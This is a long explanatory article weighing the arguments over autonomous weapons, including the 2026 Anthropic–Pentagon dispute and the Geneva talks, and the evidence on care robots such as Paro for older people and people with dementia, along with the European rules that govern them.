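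Autonomy creates its own danger because machines can respond to each other before anybody understands what is happening. In a war game that the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, described in 2020, the speed of autonomous systems led to escalation that the players hadn't intended. This was a single game with hypothetical technology, so it shows how a crisis could escalate but not how often that would happen.

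Whether autonomous weapons make war more likely also depends on who has them. Ukraine did not choose its war, and an invaded country with fewer soldiers than its attacker has a reason to replace them with machines. If cheap autonomous defences make invasion look hopeless, they could prevent wars. But an aggressor can buy the same drones, which could make invasion easier, and nobody has measured which effect is larger.

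### Should a machine ever decide to kill a person?

Some opponents would object even to an autonomous weapon that never made a mistake. They argue that killing a person is so serious that it is permissible only if another human being has considered whether that person should die. Software that matches a body to a target profile does not consider this, so in their view the killing fails to treat the victim as a person, even if a soldier could lawfully have shot him. Christof Heyns, then the UN's expert on unlawful killings, raised this concern in a 2013 report that called for national moratoriums on such weapons.

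Defenders of autonomous weapons reply that war has seldom met this standard. A gunner who shells a trench 20 kilometres away doesn't know who is in it, and nobody considers the particular person who sets off a mine. A soldier might also prefer to face a machine that has a 10% chance of killing him rather than an artillery barrage that has a 30% chance, however much thought the gunners put into it.

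An artillery gunner knows which trench she is attacking and when, and she can stop when a white flag goes up. Mines are more like autonomous weapons because their users lack this knowledge and control, and most countries have banned the kind that targets people. The comparison with artillery and mines therefore supports autonomous weapons less than their defenders suppose, though it shows that the objection isn't specific to artificial intelligence.

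Evidence can't settle whether the objection is right. The objection fairly clearly applies to weapons that attack people, or tanks and buildings with people inside, but not to an interceptor that destroys an uncrewed drone.

### What would reliable software change?

Better technology would affect these arguments differently, as the table shows. The table assumes that engineers fix the brittleness of today's models, so that a weapon recognises its targets as well in fog and unfamiliar towns as it did in testing.

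| Argument | Effect of reliable recognition |
|---|---|
| Machines could respect the law better than soldiers | Much stronger, if the software can also recognise surrender, injury and civilian use |
| A weapon that sees is safer than an unguided shell | Stronger, though terminal guidance would still provide much of the benefit |
| Nobody can fairly bear responsibility | Survives, but applies to fewer deaths |
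| Cheaper attacks make war more likely | Survives, and may grow stronger because armies would trust the weapons more |
| Machines should never decide to kill | Survives unchanged |

Someone who opposes autonomous weapons only because they make mistakes should be willing to accept them if they become reliable enough. The AI company Anthropic took a position close to this in 2026. The Hindustan Times reports that when the Pentagon was pressing AI companies to let it use their models for all lawful purposes, Anthropic refused two uses, mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

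Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a public statement in February that today's frontier AI systems "are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". He said such weapons also need oversight and safeguards that don't yet exist. He supported partly autonomous weapons like those in Ukraine, and accepted that fully autonomous ones might prove critical to national defence. He said Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on reliability, but the Pentagon had not accepted.

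The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, replied that the department had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or for autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. He insisted on access for all lawful purposes and said that no company would dictate how the department makes operational decisions. The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, and the company sued.

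On the surface, both sides rejected the same weapons for now and disagreed about who should set the limit. A government can reasonably object to a supplier vetoing lawful military decisions, but "lawful" is a weak limit here because US law doesn't prohibit autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's revised targeting doctrine, approved in April, also allows for a change in position. According to the Bloomberg story carried by NDTV, the doctrine states that the speed of future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", while acknowledging serious moral and legal dilemmas.

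Amodei's judgment was about large general-purpose models, and he published no failure rates for them in weapons. He knows his company's models, but the company also benefits from a reputation for caution. His judgment provides little evidence about the small classifiers on cheap drones, which fail for different reasons.

### What do American rules allow?

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, permits autonomous weapons under certain conditions. The 2023 text requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" and realistic testing, including against opponents who adapt. A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask an operator before continuing.

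Most new autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials twice, before formal development and again before the military fields them. Some defensive weapons are exempt, including supervised systems that protect crewed ships and bases from attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle. These supervised systems may not select people as targets. The deputy secretary can waive the senior review for urgent military need.

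The Pentagon doesn't appear to have published the update that Trump ordered in June 2026, but it is preparing to use autonomous systems much more widely. On September 30, Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered officials to prepare a military command for autonomous warfare by October 2027, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. The command is still a proposal, and parts of it may need new legislation. The Army also plans to speed up work on "autonomous fires" and combat vehicles so that units have them by the 2028 fiscal year. In official American usage, "autonomous" covers many systems that don't choose targets, so these plans don't show that the Army intends to remove people from that decision.

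### What did countries agree in Geneva?

No treaty specifically covers autonomous weapons, although the general laws of war apply to anyone who uses them. The 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts weapons such as incendiary bombs and blinding lasers, have discussed them for more than a decade. The parties met in Geneva starting on November 16, 2026, to decide whether to start negotiating a treaty on autonomous weapons.

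Around 100 countries wanted legally binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel were opposed, according to Cyprus Mail's *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026). Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed opening negotiations, according to the Associated Press report in Mint, *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*. The convention works by consensus, so any party could block negotiations.

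Countries at UN talks agreed on November 21 to spend two years drafting an instrument on autonomous weapons. The conference's president explained in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* that some delegations refused the word "negotiate", so the mandate commits countries only to "develop" or "elaborate" an instrument, depending on the translation. He said the work would clarify which weapons international humanitarian law prohibits and which it allows countries to regulate. According to Anews, a group of government experts will write the draft and recommend whether it should be a binding protocol. The result could therefore be a treaty or voluntary guidelines.

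| Who | Position |
|---|---|
| ICRC | A binding treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and restricts the rest |
| Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups | A binding treaty as soon as possible |
| About 100 countries | Legally binding rules on a short timetable |
| United States, Russia and Israel | No commitment to binding rules |

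The ICRC (2026) said it regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. Anews quotes a fuller version of the statement, in which the ICRC reminded governments that 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had called for negotiations only a month earlier. The ICRC's proposal combines two of the arguments above, as it would ban both unpredictable weapons and weapons that target people. Better software could make a weapon predictable enough to escape the first ban, but it would not affect the second.

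Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down", and its director, Nicole van Rooijen, warned that delay puts civilians at risk. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, was more hopeful and told reporters that a binding agreement was still possible.

Military powers give different reasons for resisting. The United States has argued for years that autonomous functions can reduce civilian casualties, much as the comparison with unguided shells suggests. Russia has long maintained that existing law is enough. China has supported a ban on "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, but its 2022 proposal defined them so narrowly that few real weapons would qualify. Among other things, a weapon would have to be impossible to stop once launched and able to learn and expand its abilities beyond human expectations.

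Supporters of a treaty could leave the convention and write one without the countries that object, as governments did for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster bombs in 2008. The United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty, but the treaties still made the weapons harder to sell and harder to defend in public. Such treaties can lose members when the threat of war grows. Finland, Poland and the Baltic states, all of which border Russia, have recently withdrawn from the mine ban.

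Any agreement that bans autonomous weapons but allows terminal guidance will be hard to enforce because, as the Hindustan Times notes, proof of which kind of drone attacked is likely to come only from the wreckage. The computer from Zaporizhzhia was unencrypted, but CSIS reports that Ukrainian manufacturers already encrypt their software to stop Russia from copying it.

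## Do care robots do more harm than good?

The case for care robots starts with a shortage of care workers. Wealthy countries had about five paid long-term care workers for every 100 people aged 65 and over in 2023, the same as in 2013, according to the OECD. The number ranged from 13 in Norway to 0.2 in Greece.

Demand for care is growing much faster than the care workforce has grown. In an OECD study of staff shortages, Lis, Boulhol and colleagues projected that countries would need 32% more care workers within a decade. Ageing accounts for 22 percentage points of that increase and economic growth for the rest, because richer societies buy more care. Already, among older people who struggle with at least three daily activities, half receive professional care and a quarter receive no care at all, even from family.

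Machines could narrow the gap by letting each carer do more. Lis and colleagues calculated that if productivity in care grew by 0.5% a year, demand would rise by 27% instead of 32%. Preventing any increase would take productivity growth of about 2.8% a year for ten years (1.028^10 ≈ 1.32), but they found hardly any in the sector. Robots had barely begun to contribute by 2021, when surveys found that only about 1% of care providers in Japan and the United Kingdom used expensive equipment of this kind.

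Better jobs would also reduce the shortage, since the OECD blames it on low wages, physical and mental strain, insecure contracts and low recognition. But better jobs would cost more. *Future long-term care expenditure trajectories across OECD countries* (Blavet, Lorenzoni and Rapp, 2026) projects that public spending on long-term care will almost double by 2050, to 2.8% of GDP. A separate OECD report finds that care already costs users an average of 70% of an older person's median income. A robot would therefore be valuable if it saved labour, but otherwise it would use up money that could have paid a carer.

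### What robot pets do for people with dementia

Researchers have tested Paro, the robot seal, far more than any other care robot. Sixteen of the 20 dementia studies in *Effectiveness of Robot Care Intervention and Maintenance for People with Dementia* used Paro.

The largest trial, which Wendy Moyle and colleagues published in 2017, covered 415 people with dementia in 28 Australian care homes. The researchers randomly assigned each home to one of three conditions for ten weeks: 15 minutes with Paro three afternoons a week, the same time with a Paro whose electronics were switched off, or usual care.

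In video recordings, residents given the working robot seal looked at it and talked to it more than residents given a switched-off one did. They also showed more pleasure and less agitation than residents who received usual care, but they did no better on either measure than those with the switched-off seal. Scores on a standard agitation questionnaire did not differ between the three groups. Much of the benefit may therefore come from having something soft to hold. Mervin and colleagues calculated in 2018 that reducing agitation by one point on the questionnaire cost about 13 Australian dollars with either version.

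Social Europe's *Robots in social care*, which criticizes care robots, mentions trials in Australia, Japan and Denmark that found no difference between Paro and a comparable soft toy. If the Australian trial is Moyle's, the article slightly overstates the result, because the working robot held people's attention better. One of the article's two authors works for a federation of public-service unions, whose members' jobs are at stake.

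The most recent overview, Kim and Jeon's *Care Robots as Emerging Health Technologies* (2026), combines many kinds of robot. It found 34 randomised trials with 2,476 participants and could pool results from 20 of them. Some of the 34 trials included children. Each effect is the difference between the groups' averages, measured in standard deviations, and a positive number means the robot group did better.

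| Outcome | Trials pooled | Average effect | 95% range for the average | 95% range for a new setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuropsychiatric symptoms, such as delusions or apathy | 6 | 0.44 | 0.03 to 0.84 | −0.42 to 1.30 |
| Agitation | 4 | 0.32 | −0.07 to 0.71 | −0.26 to 0.89 |
| Depression | 7 | 0.20 | −0.08 to 0.49 | −0.36 to 0.76 |
| Cognition | 4 | 0.18 | −0.62 to 0.98 | −1.11 to 1.47 |
| Quality of life | 5 | 0.15 | −0.41 to 0.71 | −0.86 to 1.16 |

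If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.44 means the average person with a robot does better than about 67% of people without one. That would be a worthwhile gain, but the estimate is fragile, losing statistical significance in five of six checks that each left out one trial. The last column gives the estimated range of effects in a place nobody has studied yet, so it matters most to a care home deciding whether to buy a robot. Every range in it includes zero. Kim and Jeon conclude that the evidence doesn't yet support routine use.

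Earlier reviews drew firmer conclusions. *From Social Robotics to Ecological Cognitive Care* collects them, including one by Ong and colleagues that pooled 14 studies. That review reported a significant reduction in agitation of 0.38 standard deviations and better mood, but no change in depression or quality of life. Kim and Jeon's estimate for agitation, 0.32, is close, but they pooled only four trials for this outcome and used a more cautious statistical method. The reviews therefore differ more in the certainty of the benefit than in its estimated size.

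Results for quality of life are inconsistent even among Paro trials. *Systematic review of the efficacy of pharmacological and non-pharmacological interventions* found seven robot studies that measured it. Two reported significant improvements, while another trial reported a significant decline in the group with Paro.

Part of the explanation may be that robots suit some residents better than others. *Effectiveness of digital technologies to engage and support the wellbeing of people* describes a ten-week study in which people with milder dementia and less agitation gained more from Paro. The residents whom staff find hardest to calm may therefore benefit least. *The use of technology by seniors with neurocognitive disorders in long-term care* describes a small Australian trial in 43 people with dementia and chronic pain. Observers saw fewer signs of pain in the Paro group, and staff gave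 less as-needed medication, but staff's own ratings of pain didn't differ between the groups.

### Human-shaped robots and robots at home

The evidence on humanoid robots is thinner. *Humanoid Robot–Assisted Support for Health Care in Older Adults* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2026) found 59 studies, of which only four were randomised trials. Thirty-four studies had 25 participants or fewer. Of the 55 that reported their length, 30 ran for a week or less, which is too short to distinguish a lasting benefit from the pleasure of something new.

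Many of these studies reported better mood, more social contact or less loneliness. Some of the longer ones found that the gains faded, or found no significant improvement in dementia symptoms, depression or quality of life. Cui and colleagues note a few harms, including medication errors and bad psychological reactions that led people to withdraw. The robots in this review mostly talk, lead exercises and run memory games, so the review provides little evidence about humanoids meant for physical work.

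One of the four trials had an unusually good comparison. In 2012, Tanaka and colleagues gave 34 healthy older Japanese women who lived alone either a small talking robot shaped like a boy or a version that couldn't talk or nod. After eight weeks, scores on tests of memory and judgement had improved in the group with the talking robot but not in the other. Because both groups received a robot, the improvement is less likely to be an effect of receiving a gift, but with so few participants it could still be due to chance.

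Karaosmanoglu, Rozendaal and colleagues (2026), in *The Deployment and Use of Social Robots for Home-Based Healthcare*, reviewed 39 studies of robots in real homes. They examined why people used or abandoned the robots, not how much the robots helped. Poor performance was a barrier in 23 studies, because of problems such as misheard speech, lost connections and trouble moving around. Users also tended to lose interest once they knew what the robot could do. Only one of the robots had been fully designed with its intended users.

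Five of the 39 studies were randomised trials, and in four of those it was unclear whether the people assessing the results knew who had a robot. This matters for loneliness, which researchers can measure only by asking people about it. In one of the studies, every participant who lived with Hyodol, a Korean talking doll, reported feeling less lonely or bored. These reports deserve to be taken seriously, but the study had no comparison group, so it can't show how participants would have felt without the doll.

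The best-known claim about loneliness has the same weakness. In 2023 the New York State Office for the Aging, which was giving the talking companion ElliQ to several hundred older people, announced a 95% reduction in loneliness. The figure seems to be the share of users who said they felt less lonely, not how much their loneliness fell. The office didn't compare users with similar people who had no robot.

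The same answers could have had several other causes. The office looked for isolated people, and people who enter a programme at a low point often improve anyway. Life was also returning to normal after the pandemic. Users who disliked ElliQ may have stopped using it and dropped out of the figures, and those who kept the free robot may have answered politely. The office reported that people spoke to ElliQ dozens of times a day. That is good evidence that they found it engaging, but they could still have been just as lonely as before.

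A state could run a much better test at little extra cost. It could draw lots to decide who on the waiting list gets a robot now and who gets one in six months, then give both groups the same loneliness questionnaire before and after. It would need about 175 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.3 standard deviations, and New York's programme is large enough for that.

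### Do robots save carers work?

A care robot could be worth buying if it helped staff, even if residents gained nothing. *A Randomized Trial Using PARO with Minimal Caregiver Involvement on Older Adults* (Inoue, Kono and colleagues, 2026) measured the effects on staff and residents. In six Japanese group homes, 85 residents with dementia spent an hour with Paro either once or three times a week for a month. Staff placed the robot on a table and otherwise did not get involved.

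Staff-reported burden fell by 3.3 points more on a 60-point scale in the homes with three sessions. Residents' symptoms improved by 2 points more on a 36-point scale, but this could have been chance. The pandemic cut the trial short, so it had too few participants to detect such a difference reliably.

Staff filled in the questionnaires and knew how often Paro came, so their hopes for it may have influenced their answers. No group went without the robot, and Paro's inventor, Takanori Shibata, co-wrote the study. Nobody reported any harm, but a study of 85 people can rule out only harms that affect more than about 3.5% of users.

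The economists Karen Eggleston, Yong Suk Lee and Toshiaki Iizuka (2021) used a 2017 survey of Japanese nursing homes to study how robots affect staff. Comparing homes with and without robots could mislead, because a well-run home may both buy robots and keep its staff. The economists therefore relied on differences in how generously Japan's prefectures subsidised robots. A larger subsidy makes a home more likely to buy a robot, and they assumed it has no other effect on staffing.

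On this estimate, robots led homes to employ more care workers and nurses on flexible contracts and made it easier to retain staff. Regular nurses' monthly pay fell, which the economists interpreted as a sign of lighter duties. The pay cut is still a loss to the nurses unless they preferred the lighter work. The estimate would be wrong if prefectures that offer larger subsidies for robots also help their nursing homes in other ways.

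A 2024 study by the same team followed homes over time. Employment and retention again rose when homes adopted robots, most clearly with monitoring robots. Carers spent a larger share of their time on tasks that need human touch, and the homes used restraints less and had fewer pressure ulcers. These outcomes matter to residents, but the robots may not have caused them. A home improving for other reasons, such as a new manager, might adopt robots and reduce restraints in the same year.

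The anthropologist James Wright came to nearly the opposite conclusion. For his book *Robots Won't Save Japan* (2023), he spent months in a Japanese care home that was trying out three robots. Staff soon stopped using Hug, a lifting robot, because wheeling it from room to room took time away from residents. Pepper, a humanoid, led exercise sessions, but a carer had to stand beside it and copy its movements so that residents could follow. Paro was more popular, but staff had to watch over it. One resident became so attached that she resisted eating or going to bed without it, and another kept trying to pull off its fur.

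Fetterolf, Elder and colleagues (2025), in *Technology & the Dynamics of Care for Older People*, draw on Wright's work to argue that robots give carers more work or different work, and sometimes make their skills less necessary. Carers spend part of their effort looking after the machine.

Wright and the economists can both be right, because they studied different things:

| | Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston | Wright |
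|---|---|---|
| Machines | Many types, with the clearest results for monitoring robots | A lifting robot, a humanoid and Paro |
| Measures | Staff numbers, retention, pay, tasks, restraints and pressure ulcers | What carers did and said during the day |
| Homes | Many, including those that chose to adopt robots | One, observed closely |
| Main weakness | Adopting homes may differ in other ways | One home may not be typical |

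The type of machine probably explains most of the difference. A sensor under a mattress works while the carer is elsewhere, but she has to stay beside a lifting robot for the whole job. Lis and colleagues describe a care provider in Tokyo where bed, bladder and ceiling sensors cut the time staff spent watching over residents at night by 37%. A lift that takes five minutes with a robot instead of three by hand adds work every time, even if it spares the carer's back.

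The measures are also compatible. A home may employ more people after buying robots because the job has become more attractive, or because the robots need looking after. Staff numbers can't distinguish these explanations, although lower turnover fits the first one better. Studies of social robots are divided too. Karaosmanoglu and colleagues found that robots reduced the burden on carers in five studies and increased it in two. Cui and colleagues report similarly mixed results for humanoids.

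### What else could a care home buy?

Most of these trials compared a robot with usual care, but a manager with a budget has other options.

The most obvious alternative to a care robot is another carer. CBS News' *Bay Area adult day care center uses AI-powered robot to entertain clients* describes Mirokai, a robot that plays music and leads trivia games for people with dementia in San Jose and costs up to $80,000. The top price is 2.4 times the median yearly pay of an American care aide, which Fetterolf and colleagues put at $33,530. An aide can lead trivia games and also help people use the toilet. Staff say the robot gives them more time for hands-on care, but the article includes no measurements of this.

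Cheaper robots don't need to save as much staff time to justify their price. Palro, a small talking humanoid, rents for about $250 a month in Japan, where care workers earn an average of $2,375 a month, according to Lis and colleagues. If a care worker puts in 160 hours a month, the robot pays for itself once it saves about 17 hours a month, or a little over half an hour a day. Time spent charging it, fetching it and explaining it to residents reduces the saving. A home that can't recruit anyone might reasonably rent one even if it saved less.

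Hoists are the alternative to robots for lifting residents, and they have a much better record. James Collins and colleagues (2004) followed six American nursing homes that introduced mechanical lifts, training and a rule against lifting by hand. Workers' compensation claims for injuries from moving residents fell by 61%, and the homes recovered the cost in under three years. The study compared the same homes before and after, so other changes may have contributed. But no published trial appears to show that a learned lifting robot injures fewer carers or residents than a hoist does. Until one does, a home that can afford only one has good reason to choose the hoist.

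When a robot is used for company, the alternative may be an animal. In 2008, Marian Banks and colleagues compared visits from a living dog and from Sony's robot dog AIBO among 38 residents of American care homes. Both reduced loneliness compared with no visits, with no significant difference between the two dogs. *Effectiveness of Companion Robot Care for Dementia* summarises an early New Zealand trial in which residents touched and talked to Paro more than they did to the home's dog. Robots also don't bite or cause allergies. But trials this small can't establish that a robot and an animal are equally good.

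Robot cats and dogs sell for about $100 to $150, compared with around $6,000 for Paro, a robot seal, according to Karaosmanoglu and colleagues. For the price of one Paro, a home could buy simple robot cats for at least 40 residents, and soft toys cost less still. Moyle's trial found little difference between a working Paro and a switched-off one except in engagement, so anyone recommending Paro should have to show that it helps residents more than the cheaper options do.

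The case for care robots is strongest when the alternative is no care at all. Someone who lives alone, sees nobody on most days and can't get a carer may gain a good deal from a companion robot that reminds her to drink and asks how she slept. She also has the most to lose if it misleads her or shuts down, because nobody else is there to notice. Robot pets in care homes carry less risk, since staff are nearby and can take them away. They probably do slightly more good than harm for residents who like them. For humanoids that do physical work, nobody has measured the benefits or the harms in enough residents to tell which is greater.

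### Will robots give residents more human contact, or less?

Supporters argue that a robot that takes over laundry, records or night checks gives carers time to sit and talk. The Japanese finding that carers' time shifted towards human touch supports this, as does the fall in night-time watching in Tokyo. Carers seem open to this division of work. In a Finnish survey of 3,800 care workers described by Social Europe, they were most accepting of robots for tasks that don't involve direct care and least accepting for tasks that involve touch.

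Saved staff time doesn't automatically go to residents. Suppose sensors save a home with 60 residents 80 hours of staff time a week. If the manager keeps everyone on, each resident could get about 11 more minutes of attention a day. If the manager cuts two full-time posts instead, residents get none of that time and may lose the short conversations that used to happen during checks.

Japan allows some homes to make the second choice. Since April 2024, its health ministry has let certain private care homes that use monitoring technology operate with 0.9 staff instead of one for every three residents who need care. In a home with 60 such residents, the minimum falls from 20 full-time staff to 18, a reduction of 80 hours a week, as in the example. A home must first try the arrangement and show that care hasn't suffered and that staff aren't under more strain.

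The lower staffing minimum is the clearest sign so far that governments may let robots replace carers' time, as Robert Sparrow and Linda Sparrow predicted in 2006. It doesn't show that residents now get less contact with carers, because many homes can't fill the posts they have and the new minimum may only legalise the staffing they already had. By contrast, the studies by Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston found that homes with robots employed more people, but their data come from before the rule changed.

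The two sides disagree about how care robots affect the time residents spend with other people, but neither has measured it. Researchers could record how many minutes a day residents spend with another person, before and after robots arrive, in care homes that adopt them at different times. Staff numbers are a poor substitute, because a carer who spends the day restarting robots counts the same as one who spends it with residents.

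### Which rules apply to care robots?

Four sets of rules cover most care robots in Europe, and they take effect at different times. The table summarizes them for a robot that uses a learned policy.

| Rule | When it applies | What it requires | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | December 2, 2027 for listed uses; August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products | Suitable training data, records of operation, human oversight, and tests of accuracy and robustness | Many companions that only talk |
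| EU Machinery Regulation | January 20, 2027 | An outside assessment if self-evolving, machine-learned behaviour performs a safety function | Possibly models frozen before sale |
| EU medical-device law | Since May 2021 | Clinical evidence for the medical purpose, and reports of serious incidents | Robots sold for chores or company |
| ISO 13482, a voluntary safety standard | Since 2014 | An assessment of physical hazards, including wrong decisions by the robot | Bad advice, attachment, loss of contact |

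The AI Act's high-risk duties were meant to start in August 2026, but an amending law that took effect in July delayed them. The duties would directly address several of the failures in learned systems. For example, a maker would have to show that its training data suit the people and places the robot is meant for, and a care home would have to assign trained people to oversee the robot. Because of the delay, early household humanoids can be on the market for up to two more years before these duties apply.

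Whether the duties apply depends on what the robot does. A companion robot that estimates its owner's emotions from her face or voice can fall under them from December 2027, while one that only chats generally doesn't. The duties apply from August 2028 to robots whose AI forms part of a medical device that needs outside approval. The rules are less clear for robots covered only by machinery law, because the EU has been changing how the two laws overlap.

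Some parts of the Act already apply to companions. Since February 2025, it has banned AI that exploits people's age or disability to distort their behaviour in a way likely to cause significant harm. Makers must also make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless it is obvious. A single notice could satisfy that rule, even for someone with dementia who may forget it.

The Machinery Regulation, which covers the physical robot, applies its strictest procedure to safety functions that depend on "self-evolving behaviour" from machine learning. If a lifting robot relies on a learned model to tell a firm hold from a crushing one, and that model keeps learning in use, an outside body has to assess it. It is arguable whether a model frozen before sale still counts as self-evolving, although it can fail in the same ways in an unfamiliar room. A maker can also avoid the procedure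 by using a conventional force limiter for the safety function. That is often good engineering, but then no outside body has to examine the learned policy that moves the arm.

Medical-device law has the strictest requirements for showing benefit. Makers must support their medical claims with clinical evidence and consider the alternatives already available. But the law applies only if the maker intends the robot for a medical purpose, such as treating a disease or monitoring a patient. The makers of two nearly identical companion robots can therefore have very different duties if one promises to treat depression and the other promises good company.

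Classification as a medical device doesn't prove that a robot works. Inoue and colleagues note that the US Food and Drug Administration treats Paro as a biofeedback device of moderate risk, but this doesn't mean the agency found that it calms people with dementia. The agency has begun to let makers of devices with learned models agree planned updates with it in advance, so that they don't need new permission for each retraining. This makes faults easier to fix, but it works only if the agreed tests catch any movement that retraining has made worse.

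ISO 13482 covers personal care robots, including those that carry, support or move people. It requires makers to identify hazards, reduce them and check the result, and it covers harm caused by a robot's wrong decisions. It doesn't specify how many lifts a learned policy must complete without failure before anyone should trust it with a frail person, or how many more it must complete after an update.

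What happens to the staff hours a robot saves depends on minimum staffing levels and on what governments and families pay for. No rule in the table covers this, so a robot could meet every safety requirement and still leave residents with fewer people to talk to.
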